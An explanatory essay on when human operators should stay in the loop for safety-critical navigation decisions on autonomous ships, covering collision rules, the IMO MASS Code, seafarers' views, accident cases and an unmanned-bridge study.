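# When human operators should stay in the loop for safety-critical AI decisions at sea

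## How ships are navigated and what a person in the loop does

Maritime autonomy is the use of computer systems to do the navigational work of a ship's officers: keeping a lookout, judging whether another ship is a danger, and choosing a course and speed. Such systems already operate in harbours and at sea. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, adopted a safety code for cargo ships that use them. This code, the Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) Code, took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not yet mandatory. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), a binding version is due to follow by July 2030 and enter into force on 1 January 2032.

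Governments and shipowners therefore have a few years to settle how much of a safety-critical navigation decision a person should make. A decision is safety-critical when a wrong choice of course, speed or route can lead to a collision, a grounding or loss of life. One position is that people should keep making these decisions until AI has shown that it performs robustly in rare serious situations, gives reasoning that people can check, and behaves reliably when it reaches its limits. Whether that position is right depends partly on what people on the bridge do now.

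The master commands the ship and is responsible for its safe operation, but for much of the day another officer, the watchkeeper, has charge of navigation. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *Watchkeeping Standards* (2013) reprints the international standards for this job. Under these standards, the watchkeeper acts as the master's representative, may not leave the bridge until relieved, and must call the master immediately for fog, worrying traffic, a steering failure or any doubt. If there is no time to wait for the master, the watchkeeper must act alone.

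### One encounter, from first detection to all clear

Take a cargo ship heading north at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour) on a clear afternoon. A second cargo ship, heading west at 9 knots, is about 8 miles away, 35 degrees to the right of the first ship's bow. Neither crew has done anything wrong, but if neither ship changes course or speed, they will pass dangerously close in about half an hour.

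The watchkeeper's first task is to find other ships. Rule 5 of the COLREGs, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, requires a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means" (reproduced in the US Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*). The watchkeeper looks out of the window, checks the radar, and reads other ships' AIS signals, which are radio broadcasts of their identity, position, course and speed. Under the watchkeeping standards, the lookout also includes watching for people in the water, wrecks, debris, and ships or aircraft in distress.

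The next step is to check for a risk of collision. The old method, which still works, is to take a compass bearing of the other ship, wait, and take another. If the distance is shrinking and the bearing hardly moves, the ships are heading for the same spot. Here the bearing moves only from 35 to 33 degrees in fifteen minutes, while the distance falls from 7.9 miles to 4.2. Under Rule 7, a risk of collision exists if the bearing does not appreciably change or if there is any doubt.

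Radar and AIS displays put numbers on the same judgement. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance the two ships will reach if both hold their course and speed. To work it out, treat the first ship as standing still. The other ship starts 4.5 miles east and 6.5 miles north of it, and relative to it moves west at 9 knots and south at 12. The distance stops shrinking after

(4.5 × 9 + 6.5 × 12) ÷ (9² + 12²) = 118.5 ÷ 225 ≈ 0.53 hours,

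or about 32 minutes. At that moment the other ship will be 0.24 miles west and 0.18 miles north, which puts it 0.3 miles away. That is some 550 metres between two large ships that cannot stop quickly, and most masters would want far more room in open water.

The watchkeeper must therefore act, and the COLREGs determine which ship gives way. When two power-driven ships cross, Rule 15 requires the one with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side, here the northbound ship, to keep out of the way and, if it can, avoid crossing ahead. Rule 17 requires the other ship to hold its course and speed so that its movements stay predictable. Rule 8 adds that a change of course should be made in ample time and be large enough for the other crew to notice, and it discourages a series of small changes.

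If the watchkeeper turns 40 degrees to starboard at the fifteen-minute mark, the CPA grows from 0.3 miles to about 2, and the northbound ship passes behind the other. The same turn ten minutes later would give a CPA of a little under one mile.

After the turn, Rule 8 requires the crew to check the effect of the manoeuvre until the other ship is "finally past and clear". The watchkeeper tracks the ship's bearing and distance, confirms that the gap is opening as planned, and only then returns to the old course. If the westbound ship turns unexpectedly in the meantime, the watchkeeper starts the whole assessment again.

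### Where the rules call for judgement

The crossing above is about as simple as an encounter gets. If a group of fishing boats lay to the east, where the turn would take the ship, the watchkeeper might slow down instead. If the crew were on the westbound ship, they would have to hold their course while a ship that should turn kept approaching. Rule 17 permits them to act once it becomes apparent that the other ship is not taking proper action, and requires them to act once the other ship can no longer prevent the collision alone. The rule does not specify a distance or time at which either condition is met.

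Rule 2 extends this openness to all the rules. It does not excuse a master or crew who neglect a precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen", even one that no other rule mentions. It also allows a departure from the rules when special circumstances make it necessary to avoid immediate danger. A crew can therefore be at fault even when they follow the steering rules to the letter, and can be right to break them. Rule 5 similarly sets no numerical threshold for a "proper" lookout or a "full appraisal", and what counts as proper changes with fog, darkness and traffic.

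The COLREGs are harder to apply when more than two ships meet. In *Resolving Legal Ambiguities for Safe MASS Navigation*, Verma, Varghese and colleagues point out that the rules describe encounters between pairs of ships and give no explicit order of priority when several duties overlap. Their example is a deep-laden tanker in a narrow channel that must hold its course for one ship, give way to another and keep clear of a third that it is overtaking. Courts have settled some of these priorities. In the *Ever Smart* case of 2021, the UK Supreme Court ruled that the narrow-channel rule displaces the crossing rule for a ship about to enter a channel only once that ship is on its final approach. Verma and colleagues say that experienced officers handle such conflicts by reading the traffic as a whole and cooperating with the other ships.

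The CPA does not remove the need for this. It is a forecast that fails as soon as either ship manoeuvres or a sensor is wrong. My Sailing Course's *Closest Point of Approach (CPA)* (2024), a glossary entry for sailors, warns that a large value does not by itself prove a situation safe. Some engineers have also tried to express the vaguer language of the COLREGs in numbers. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a method based on fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true. The method turns distance, relative speed and manoeuvrability into graded advice such as "slightly adjust" or "strongly avoid". The advice is easy to read, but a person still had to set the limits of each grade.

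### What an autonomous navigation system takes over

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* defines an autonomous navigation system as one that can navigate a ship without human intervention under specified conditions. The system carries out its tasks in the same order as the watchkeeper.

Navigation starts with sensing what is around the ship. Radar works in darkness and fog but can miss small or weak echoes. AIS gives a ship's name and speed, but only for ships that transmit, and a hostile sender can fake the signal. Cameras show what an object looks like but are much less useful in poor visibility. Because each sensor fails differently, designers combine them. The system in *NavEYE* (2026) first pairs AIS reports with radar echoes, then merges each pair using weights that depend on distance, and finally matches the result to the ships in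 the camera picture. Tracking software follows each object over time and estimates its course and speed, which are used to calculate the CPA.

This technology can help navigators without replacing anyone. For example, *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) describes augmented-reality displays, pioneered by the Japanese manufacturer Furuno, that use combined AIS and camera data.

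A conventional planning algorithm usually chooses the manoeuvre. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes a common type, scenario-based model predictive control. At each step the software simulates a limited set of course and speed changes and gives each a score that combines the risk of collision, a penalty for breaking the COLREGs and the effort of the manoeuvre. In the crossing encounter, holding course takes no effort but has a high collision risk, while a bold turn to starboard takes some effort but adds little else to the score. The software picks the option with the lowest score, then repeats the calculation with fresh data, which does the job of the watchkeeper's checking. An autopilot or similar controller steers the chosen course, a task that was automated on ships long ago.

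*COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) cites work on other planners, including velocity obstacles, which rule out every course and speed that leads to a collision, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns a steering policy by trial and error in simulation. But Verma and colleagues found that almost all commercial products and academic prototypes encode only Rule 8 and Rules 13 to 17, because those rules, unlike Rule 2, translate neatly into geometry.

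The components often grouped together as "AI" fail in different ways. In a conventional planner, engineers write the scoring rules and can inspect them, so they can usually trace a bad choice to a bad weight or bad input. Learned perception uses a neural network trained on labelled images to recognise objects such as ships and buoys. It runs fast enough for live use, but it recognises only a short list of categories and becomes unreliable on scenes unlike its training data. Christensen and colleagues give fires and diver-down flags as examples of hazards that often fall outside that data.

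A vision-language model is a general model trained on images and text from across the internet. It can connect an object with its meaning, such as recognizing that a diver-down flag means people are in the water and the ship should keep away. Because the model is slower, the prototype that Christensen and colleagues built uses a quick anomaly detector to call on it only when something looks unusual. The model may then choose only among short paths that other software has already checked for open water. The planner's good record in ordinary crossings is not evidence that the vision-language model will respond correctly to a diver-down flag.

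### In the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

A person is in the loop when they must make or approve a decision before the ship acts on it. In the crossing encounter, the system might propose a 40-degree turn and wait for the watchkeeper to accept. A person is on the loop when the system starts the turn by itself while they supervise and can override it. People are out of the loop when nobody is following the decision closely enough to change it in time. An owner may intend this, but it can also happen unintentionally, such as when an officer who is supposed to be supervising turns to paperwork.

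Having time to override the system matters as much as having the authority to do so. A ten-minute delay reduced the northbound ship's clearance by about a mile, and someone who looks up from other work at minute twenty has to understand the traffic before an override is useful. Takeover, the passage of control from the system to a person, includes the time needed to understand the traffic as well as the act of taking the controls, which may take a second.

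None of these terms specifies where the person is. A remote operations centre lets people operate some or all of a ship's functions from elsewhere. An operator there who gives every steering order is in the loop even if the ship is hundreds of miles away, whereas being on the bridge does not keep an officer in the loop while asleep. Location still matters because the operator ashore depends on a data link and on what the cameras capture. At most existing centres, each operator looks after one vessel, according to Christensen and colleagues, but the industry's longer-term aim is for one person or a small team to supervise many.

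### From four degrees of autonomy to single functions

When IMO first reviewed its treaties with autonomous ships in mind, it sorted the ships into four degrees of autonomy. A degree one ship has automated processes and decision support, with seafarers on board to operate it and take control. A degree two ship is controlled remotely but still has seafarers on board. A degree three ship is controlled remotely and has no seafarers on board. A degree four ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself. When the review finished in 2021, IMO still expected to write a code "suitable for all four degrees of autonomy".

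IMO's scheme mixes two questions, who decides and where the people are, and gives the whole ship a single degree of autonomy. A fully crewed ship might have software that avoids collisions unaided in the open ocean but leaves that work to the crew near port. The ship would have seafarers aboard, as at degree one, and software that makes decisions by itself, as at degree four. IMO had accepted that a ship might change degree during a voyage, which made the label even less useful.

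The MASS Code applies to each autonomous or remotely operated function, even where people on board handle the others, and has no numbered degrees of autonomy. It divides navigation into voyage planning, situational awareness, avoidance of collisions and groundings, and the execution and monitoring of the route. For each function, the ship's documents should identify which person or software performs it, who or what supervises, and whether they are on board or ashore. The answers can change from one phase of the voyage to the next. In *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, Georgios Kasimatis of DNV, a classification society that sets technical standards for ships and checks that ships meet them, explains that this approach is practical because autonomy will arrive function by function and system by system. One ship can thus have a person in the loop for its voyage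 plan, which the system cannot change under the Code without the master's approval, and on the loop for collision avoidance.

### The limits of the ship and of its systems

The Code has separate terms for the limits of a whole ship and those of a single system. The operational envelope describes what the ship can safely do and in which conditions. It might set a maximum wind speed, a minimum visibility, or a maximum number of other ships within six nautical miles. An operational design domain is the range of conditions in which one system works as intended. A camera system might need daylight and clear air, while the radar needs neither.

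Suppose that ship runs into fog. The cameras are now outside their design domain, but if the envelope allows navigation by radar and AIS at a lower speed, the ship is still within its envelope. This is a degraded state, a departure from normal that could lead to something worse. If the radar then fails and the ship can no longer stay within its envelope, it should enter a fallback state that its designers have defined in advance, such as stopping and holding position. IMO also defines an unsafe state, in which a system is outside the envelope because of faults or failures and has not reached a fallback state.

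## The case for keeping people in the decision until AI is proven

The argument that people should stay in the loop for the time being has four premises:

1. Much of the harm at sea comes from rare serious situations.
2. Good performance in routine traffic is weak evidence of good performance in those situations.
3. Reasoning that people can check lets a person catch an error, and a reliable fallback limits the damage when nobody catches it.
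4. Until a system has shown robust performance in rare serious situations, checkable reasoning and a reliable fallback, removing the person removes a protection that nothing has replaced.

The conclusion is that a person should go on making or approving safety-critical navigation decisions until a system has shown all three.

### Whether the conclusion follows

Premise 2 is mostly arithmetic. Suppose that one encounter in 10,000 is of a dangerous and unusual kind, and that a system gets half of these wrong but handles everything else perfectly. Its success rate is 99.995%. Over 20,000 encounters, the expected number of failures is

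20,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/2 = 1,

and the chance of no failure at all is about e⁻¹, or 37%. An owner could easily run this system for 20,000 encounters, see a perfect record and conclude that it was safe.

Premise 1 is harder to defend. People who make the argument tend to assume it rather than support it with accident figures, and ships also run aground on quiet nights because the officer on watch has fallen asleep. The larger the share of harm from such ordinary lapses, the less a weakness in rare situations matters overall.

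Premise 3 groups a reliable fallback with checkable reasoning, but only the fallback can make up for a missing person. A ship can stop and hold position without anyone watching, whereas an explanation can't prevent an accident unless somebody reads it in time. Once nobody is following the decision, the explanation is useful mainly to the engineers and inspectors who approve the system. They can use it to check whether the system made good choices for reasons that will hold in other situations.

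Premise 4 assumes that the person is an effective safeguard. An officer with the time, information and skill to spot a bad manoeuvre is one, but removing an officer who accepts whatever the system proposes loses very little. Albrecht, Braun and colleagues call such acceptance rubber-stamping in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*. They also say that even experts are prone to automation bias, which means giving an automated system's output more weight than their own better judgement. Takeover experiments could test how often this happens to people on standby.

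The wish to survive is another reason to expect people to protect a ship well. In *MASS*, an article for the Nautical Institute's magazine, Captain Aly Elsayed (2023) argues that it makes masters on board cautious, so that they refuse to leave port in bad weather or turn back halfway through an offshore job. Elsayed expects the effect to be weaker or absent when nobody is aboard, so the argument supports keeping a master on the bridge more than it supports keeping an operator ashore.

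Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also depends on the principle that nobody should give up a working protection before there is a substitute. This principle is sensible when the risk of going without the protection is unknown, but less so when keeping it has serious drawbacks.

The premises also do not show that a person must approve each decision beforehand. A watchkeeper who sees the system begin a 40-degree turn, and has several minutes to reverse it, gives much the same protection as one who approved the turn in advance. The argument supports keeping somebody able to correct the decision in time, which a person on the loop could do for many decisions in open water. Prior approval matters more where a wrong turn is impossible to undo, as in a narrow channel.

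### AI that knows when it is unsure

Researchers at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, make a detailed case for premise 2 in *Autonomous ships are on the horizon*. They start from the shipping industry's rule for approving new equipment, which is that a product must be shown to be fully capable of its task. For software that makes decisions, they take this to mean coping with any situation the ship may meet. They doubt any system can do this, because every training dataset is finite. Their example is several ships meeting close together, where the right action depends on "good seamanship". The system has most likely never encountered that situation and will have to guess.

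The researchers would therefore hand over tasks in stages, starting with an electronic lookout, since AI is already good at identifying ships and buoys and measuring distances. Before software makes safety-critical decisions, they want it to detect when its output is uncertain and alert the user. After that, they want methods for understanding why it makes particular decisions, with thorough testing of both. In the meantime, operators ashore could take control when the system reports high uncertainty or navigation becomes complex, provided the handover is safe and timely. SINTEF presents this as an operational solution that does not solve the underlying problem.

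A system's reported confidence is useful only if it matches the system's results. Of the manoeuvres rated as 95% likely to be safe, about 95 in 100 should turn out safe. Engineers can check this against familiar traffic. But the confidence estimate comes from the same finite data as the decision, so in an unfamiliar scene the system can be both wrong and highly confident. An operator who steps in only when the system reports low confidence would then not intervene.

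The SINTEF researchers are also writing about machine learning. Conventional planners do not extrapolate from training examples, but the rules engineers write for them usually leave out Rule 2. When several ships meet in an awkward pattern, such a planner precisely solves a simplified version of the problem and may have no measure of uncertainty to report. So premise 2 holds for conventional planners too, but fixing them would require finding out which situations the rules fail to cover, not just improving the uncertainty estimate.

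### What seafarers' organisations ask for

The organisations that represent seafarers and shipmasters are less hostile to automation than their reputation suggests. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), a global union federation, worked with two Korean institutes to interview 17 seafarers and seafarers' representatives. According to ITF's *Shipping can be greener, safer and more efficient* (2023), the interviewees saw autonomous ships as a chance to solve several problems in shipping. They also wanted the technology to be transparent and reliable, and crews' expertise to be central to decisions. Transparency and reliability are close to two of the argument's three conditions. However, 17 interviews are too few to show how widely seafarers share these views.

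Nautilus International, a union for maritime professionals, takes a similar position. David Appleton, its head of professional and technical, said in *What's going on with autonomous ships?* (2024) that the union does not oppose autonomous ships. They could take over mundane tasks and create jobs ashore that are easier to combine with family life. The union objects to owners replacing experienced officers with cheaper alternatives, such as AI or one master running several ships from a remote operations centre.

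These bodies have turned their views into proposed rules. *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025) is a draft submission to IMO from Germany and other sponsors, including the ITF, the International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations (IFSMA) and the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners. The draft would require enough people, on board or ashore, to respond effectively to emergencies and system failures. Remote operators who keep a watch would need the same qualifications as officers at sea and training in remote operation. Anyone taking over a watch or a command remotely would first need enough time to become familiar with the ship.

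The draft does not require a person to approve each change of course. It keeps a master responsible for the ship at all times, whatever the mode of operation, but software could still avoid collisions under supervision. The sponsors also wanted IMO to wait until after the non-mandatory Code, when there would be experience to draw on, before considering whether one master could be responsible for several ships. Nautilus International's *Union gets results for seafarer safety at IMO committee* (2025) reports that IMO did so.

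In early 2026 Nautilus went further, preparing a motion for a British trade union conference that called for a legally guaranteed "human in the loop" in all safety-critical decisions. The union wants a qualified person to approve these decisions. In *Young members urged to support union's campaign*, McPherson quotes its director of organising, Martyn Gray, who fears that total automation could harm "safety, jobs, and skilling". His concerns about jobs and skilling would remain even if the software never made a mistake.

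### What seafarers themselves think

Jobs were also a concern in the best-known survey of seafarers on this subject, which is now eight years old. The Nautilus Federation, a group of 21 unions, questioned almost 1,000 maritime professionals from about a dozen countries. They ranged from captains and chief engineers to cadets and cooks, according to Ship & Boat International's *Autonomy under scrutiny* (2018). The results appeared in Nautilus Federation's *No Hands on Deck?* (2018):

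| Opinion | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Unmanned, remotely controlled ships threaten safety at sea | 85% |
| Automation threatens seafaring jobs | 84% |
| More automation and fewer seafarers would not improve safety | 82% |
| Automation has the potential to make shipping safer | 61% |

When asked how automation could make shipping safer, 80% of respondents chose autonomous systems on ships with crews, and 20% chose unmanned ships. Most therefore accepted the technology but wanted to keep the crew.

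The respondents had an obvious interest in the outcome, and unions campaigning on the issue ran the survey, but that does not make the answers wrong. For example, some manufacturers were predicting that commercially viable unmanned or remotely controlled ships would be in service by 2020. Of the respondents, 83% doubted this, and the doubters were largely right. But the survey covered what crew members, including cooks and captains, thought of remotely controlled ships in 2018. It did not measure how well today's software avoids collisions.

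In more recent Norwegian research, Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik analysed written comments from 1,009 captains and mates and grouped them into 12 concerns, listed in NTNU's *Why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships*. Several closely match the argument's premises. Officers wanted reliable systems, backups that take over after a fault, and a person able to intervene. One wrote that autonomous ships "must be piloted over a long period with personnel on board". Another did not want to meet an autonomous ship in waves above four metres unless it took the bad-weather route that crews use.

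Aalberg was surprised by how many officers worried most about their own skills. They expected to become mentally lazy and to rely too much on the technology. If they are right, premise 4 weakens the longer the arrangement lasts, because the person kept as a safeguard gets less practice each year.

*Pride and mistrust?*, a questionnaire study of 2,016 bridge officers on Norwegian vessels, tested whether officers distrust autonomous ships out of professional pride. Officers who were more committed to their profession trusted autonomy less, especially the younger ones. But commitment and the other factors in the model accounted for little of the variation in trust, so most of the scepticism must have other causes.

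### AI as an aid to the watchkeeper

Some of the companies that sell and use this technology also want to keep people in the loop. *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* (The Maritime Executive, September 2026) includes statements from two of them. Yarden Gross, chief executive of Orca AI, which makes a system that assists watchkeepers, said that the product automates repetitive tasks and that "the human in the loop is always going to be there". Torsten Pedersen, who manages the ships owned by the container line CMA CGM through its subsidiary CMA Ships, argued that the technology helps able and motivated crews do their best but cannot make up for poor ones.

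Pedersen's evidence comes from Seaspan, a shipowner where he helped expand the use of Orca AI from small trials to 100 ships. His team used the system's data to study how captains manoeuvred into and out of port, gave them feedback, and saw what the article calls immediate safety improvements. The team also found that some risky patterns came from local pilots' decisions, and used the data to discuss them.

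The Maritime Executive adds that "real-world test data" suggests a lower risk of collision in difficult situations, but it gives no counts of encounters or near misses, or any other figures, and no comparison with similar ships that lacked the system. At Seaspan, the improvement came from managers reviewing voyages afterwards and coaching their captains, which could work well even if the system's live warnings were useless.

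Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022) studied advice during an encounter more directly, in a simulator experiment reported in *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*. The 19 Swedish participants, seven of them final-year students, each sailed three traffic scenarios of about 25 minutes, some with and some without a Wärtsilä system that suggests changes of course or speed. In interviews afterwards, they described the system as an advisory tool that let them see how a traffic situation could unfold, which the researchers say most navigators find difficult to do unaided.

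The scenarios were easy, each with three ships in good visibility and no wind or current, and every participant was already neutral or positive about such aids. The system also assumes that other ships will hold their course and speed, so, like a CPA calculation, its preview fails when one of them turns. The interviews are good evidence that navigators would find the tool useful in ordinary traffic, but they do not show that it prevents collisions. Premise 2 applies to a system that aids navigators as much as to one that replaces them.

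Using AI as an aid avoids one weakness in the argument. Albrecht and colleagues distinguish a person who can veto an otherwise autonomous system from a person who makes the decision with the system's help. They think vetoing tends either to slow the system down or to become a formality. A watchkeeper who assesses the traffic before consulting the software is involved from the start. Automation bias can still affect that watchkeeper, but they at least have an independent judgement to compare with the software's advice.

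### "Not yet" and "never"

Supporters of keeping a human in the loop disagree about whether the requirement should ever end. The SINTEF researchers think AI is not yet ready to take full command, and say only time will tell whether it ever will be. Elsayed would also allow exceptions, letting a ship sail without a master aboard once the risks are clearly quantified and emergency help is nearby, as it might be near a wind farm.

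In the Nautical Institute's *NI finds mariners pragmatic about the introduction of automation*, the institute's David Patraiko says that people need to trust either that a system will not fail or that it will fail gradually enough for those on board to take over. Crews could leave the ship only if the system were trusted not to fail, which is a very demanding standard.

The Nautilus motion has no end date and no test that a system could pass. Gross's "always" has neither, though it reads more as a prediction about the market than as a rule. Pedersen does not expect unmanned ships in his lifetime, except for trials, because nobody will want a ship stuck in the Pacific with no one aboard. That is a good reason to carry people who can make repairs, but it has little to do with who should make collision-avoidance decisions, since a ship could have engineers on board and still leave those decisions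 to software.

Missed forecasts are a reason to doubt the next forecast, but they do not support "never" either. Rolls-Royce and Kongsberg, which were both developing the technology, predicted oceangoing autonomous vessels by 2025. In late 2024, Nautilus International could point to only a few genuinely autonomous ships, all small and built for limited purposes. Keeping a person in the loop after a system has met all three conditions requires reasons other than performance, such as responsibility for the outcome. Albrecht and colleagues think such reasons are decisive for autonomous weapons. For less ethically sensitive uses, they find it difficult to say what ethical barrier would remain once a system was demonstrably safe.

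### Objections to waiting

One objection to "not yet" is that nobody has said how good AI must be. The SINTEF researchers acknowledge that the specific criteria for entrusting a ship to AI are unknown. If AI must cope with every possible situation, and finite data make that impossible, then "not yet" means "never" in practice. Supporters can reply by choosing a more realistic standard. The sponsors of the German draft wanted autonomous ships to be as safe as people expect a conventionally operated ship to be, and Elsayed describes the aim of the Code in much the same way. To apply that standard, someone still has to decide which ships and accidents to compare and how certain the result must be.

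Critics can also point out that human watchkeepers never had to meet the three conditions. Officers qualify through training, examinations and time at sea. No examiner tests them on every rare situation, and experienced people often cannot explain exactly why they acted as they did. The best reply is that a thousand ships running the same software may all make the same mistake in an unusual encounter, whereas if one officer misjudges it, officers on other ships may well judge it correctly. That justifies testing a system more thoroughly than any single officer, but not expecting perfection from it while accepting much less from the crew.

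The most serious objection is that waiting may lead to more deaths. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fleet has ten serious accidents a year, eight in ordinary conditions and two in rare situations. An autonomous system cuts accidents in ordinary conditions from eight to two, because it never gets tired, but raises those in rare situations from two to six. The total falls from ten to eight, so keeping people in charge would mean two more accidents a year, even though the system is three times as dangerous in rare situations. If the system instead raised accidents in rare situations to nine, the total would be 11 and waiting would be right.

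The owner cannot tell from the system's record in ordinary traffic which of these cases applies, and that is the strongest reply from those who would wait. They can add that a fleet may get part of the benefit straight away by using the software as a lookout and adviser. But this reply holds only while somebody is gathering the missing evidence. A trial can help supply it by recording what the software would have done in each difficult encounter while an officer makes the decision. If owners keep the officer but never collect those records, in ten years they will know no more than they do now about how the software handles rare situations.

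## The case for an unmanned bridge within set limits

Some shipowners and equipment makers think the officer can already leave the bridge for part of a voyage. They argue that on some stretches of sea, difficult situations are so rare and develop so slowly that the software will either handle them or have time to call someone from elsewhere on the ship.

An officer on the midnight-to-four watch of an ore carrier in mid-ocean may not see another ship all night. The officer must still keep checking the horizon and the radar screen, at the hours when people are sleepiest, for a danger that will probably not appear. Software does this as well at four in the morning as at noon. With enough cameras, it can also monitor every direction at once, while an officer who is looking ahead or filling in the log is not looking astern.

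The open ocean also demands less judgement than a port approach. When another ship appears, it is usually alone, so the conflicting duties that arise among several ships are seldom a problem, and the rules that apply are mostly the ones engineers already encode. There is usually plenty of time as well. In *DFFAS+ 概要説明*, the DFFAS+ Consortium, a group of 53 Japanese companies developing autonomous ships, treats time as the main difference between ships and cars. In its view, a car must reach a high level of automation through its system alone, while a ship can do so by combining its system with operating procedures.

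Supporters also point to a shortage of crew. Japan had 4.59 vacancies for every seafarer looking for work in May 2025, compared with 1.26 across all occupations, according to *現場の知見で未来を創る*, a presentation by Kuwahara (桑原, 2026), one of the consortium's project directors. If owners cannot hire enough officers, the realistic alternative to software may be a small, tired crew.

### How a lone watchkeeper fails

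Two accidents in 2025 show the kind of failure that supporters want to prevent. Early on 22 May, the NCL Salten, a 135-metre container ship, missed a turn in the Trondheim fjord in Norway. It ran ashore at about 16 knots and stopped a few metres from a house. Nobody was hurt. The second officer, who was alone on watch, told police that he had fallen asleep.

The other accident, on 10 March, was worse. The container ship Solong hit the tanker Stena Immaculate, which was anchored off England's Humber estuary with a cargo of aviation fuel. Both ships caught fire and one of Solong's crew died. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch set out the basic facts in an interim report that April. Solong's master had taken over the watch at about seven in the morning and was alone on the bridge. The ship was making 16.4 knots when it struck the tanker at 9:47. Visibility in the area varied between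 a quarter of a mile and two miles, and neither ship had a dedicated lookout on its bridge.

Solong's encounter should be easy for software. The tanker was large, made of steel and not moving. If radar picked it up at 12 miles, a ship at 16.4 knots would have had almost 44 minutes' warning, and on a steady course the predicted closest point of approach would have stayed near zero the whole time. NCL Salten needed only an autopilot that followed the planned route through the turn.

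However, both failures have simpler remedies than an empty bridge. International rules already require most ships to carry a watch alarm, which calls other officers if the watchkeeper does not respond to it every few minutes. A second person on the bridge is another remedy. The watchkeeping standards allow an officer to be the sole lookout in daylight, but only after weighing the visibility, the traffic and the nearness of dangers. An owner could also keep the officer on watch and install collision-avoidance software as a backup.

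Neither accident happened in the open ocean. One ship was in a fjord and the other was passing an anchorage in poor visibility, and cautious limits on an unmanned bridge would exclude both situations. The accidents therefore support using software to watch over the officer near the coast more directly than they support removing the officer in mid-ocean. Supporters of an unmanned bridge can still claim an indirect benefit, because officers who sleep through the quiet nights of an ocean crossing should be more alert when they reach the coast. That is plausible, but it depends on owners letting officers rest during the saved hours instead of employing fewer officers.

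### The claim that people cause 80% of accidents

Supporters usually cite a statistic to extend the argument from two accidents to shipping as a whole. The Nippon Foundation (2026), a Japanese charity that funds the country's autonomous ship programme, attributes about 80% of marine accidents to human error and expects crewless navigation to improve safety by reducing it. The foundation's *New Container Vessel (New Container Vessel Working Group)*, which covers the same programme, gives the figure as "roughly 70%". *自動運航船技術を活用した内航海運の課題解決*, a page from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, gives 70 to 80% as a figure people cite. Kuwahara's presentation attributes about 80% of navigational accidents to human error, apparently based on a 2022 Japan Coast Guard report.

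The spread between 70 and 80% matters less than the difference in what the figures cover. A share of navigational accidents leaves out many engine failures and fires that a share of all marine accidents would include. In a 2021 article, *Searching for the origins of the myth*, Krzysztof Wróbel traced the citations behind the 80% figure. He called it a myth because writers repeat it from one publication to the next with little attention to the underlying data and definitions.

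Even an accurate figure would depend on what investigators count as human error. When an officer falls asleep, the error is obvious. But somebody also drew up the roster that left the officer tired, and somebody decided that one person on the bridge was enough. Automation still relies on people like these and adds others, including the engineers who write the planner's scoring rules and the technicians who maintain its cameras.

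Thomas Porathe and colleagues raised a more basic problem in *At least as safe as manned shipping?* (2018). Accident statistics record human failures but omit the accidents that crews prevented by noticing a failing engine, a bad chart or another ship's mistake, because there was nothing anyone had to report. Porathe and colleagues also expect automation to cause accidents of its own, which cannot appear in the records of conventional ships.

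Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country's ships have 100 accidents a year, 80 of them due to human error, and that autonomous systems would prevent 60 of those, leaving 40 in total. Suppose also that crews now prevent accidents in 1,000 dangerous situations a year, and that the systems would mishandle one in 20 of these, adding 50 accidents. If new kinds of failure add another 15, the total is 105, slightly worse than before. If the systems mishandled only one in 50, the total would be 75. Human error causes 80% of the original accidents in both cases, but whether the systems reduce accidents depends on the share of dangerous situations they would mishandle, which nobody routinely collects data on.

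This criticism weakens the case for an unmanned bridge in mid-ocean less than it weakens the case for crewless ships. The watchkeeper should have fewer situations to rescue on a quiet passage, and the crew would still be on board to deal with a fire or an engine failure. Supporters of the narrower proposal would do better to drop the 80% figure and count what officers do on ocean watches.

### The conditional unmanned bridge study

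A study announced in June 2026 may produce such a count. Four companies agreed to work out the concept of a "conditional unmanned bridge": the ship operator Polaris Shipping, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, its sister company Avikus, which develops autonomous navigation systems, and the classification society ABS. Their test case is one of Polaris's very large ore carriers, a ship that can carry about 325,000 tonnes. These ships spend much of their working lives far from land.

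According to ABS (2026), the bridge would be unmanned only in "specific low-risk conditions", such as an open-ocean passage, and not for the whole voyage. Each company has its own task:

- Polaris will study how its ore carriers operate and derive numerical limits from the work of real crews, including how quickly people respond.
- Avikus will define how the navigation system should operate and what it needs to be able to do.
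- HD Hyundai Heavy Industries will identify changes to the design of the ship.
- ABS will review safety, compare the concept with current regulations and standards, and collect the findings.

The companies will then revise the concept together and publish the results. The agreement covers only a study on paper and does not commit anyone to sail a ship with an empty bridge. The companies have not said how many people would stay on board, where they would be or whether one would be on call. The plan to measure crew response times implies that somebody would be available to return to the bridge. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* adds that the study will test the potential to reduce labour hours, so the crew may not get all the saved time as rest.

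Response time determines which encounters a person could still influence. Suppose the ore carrier makes 14 knots and meets a ship coming the other way at 16. They close at 30 knots, so if radar detects the other ship at 12 miles, they will meet in 24 minutes. If the ore carrier must turn by the time they are 4 miles apart, the crew have 16 minutes. An officer who needs ten minutes to wake up, reach the bridge and understand the traffic will be in time.

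If the other vessel were instead a small wooden fishing boat lying still without AIS, radar might first detect it at 3 miles. If the ore carrier must turn by 1 mile, that leaves less than nine minutes. The same officer would arrive too late, and the software would have to deal with the boat on its own. The crew would in effect be on the loop for large ships but out of the loop for small boats, even on the same night in the same waters.

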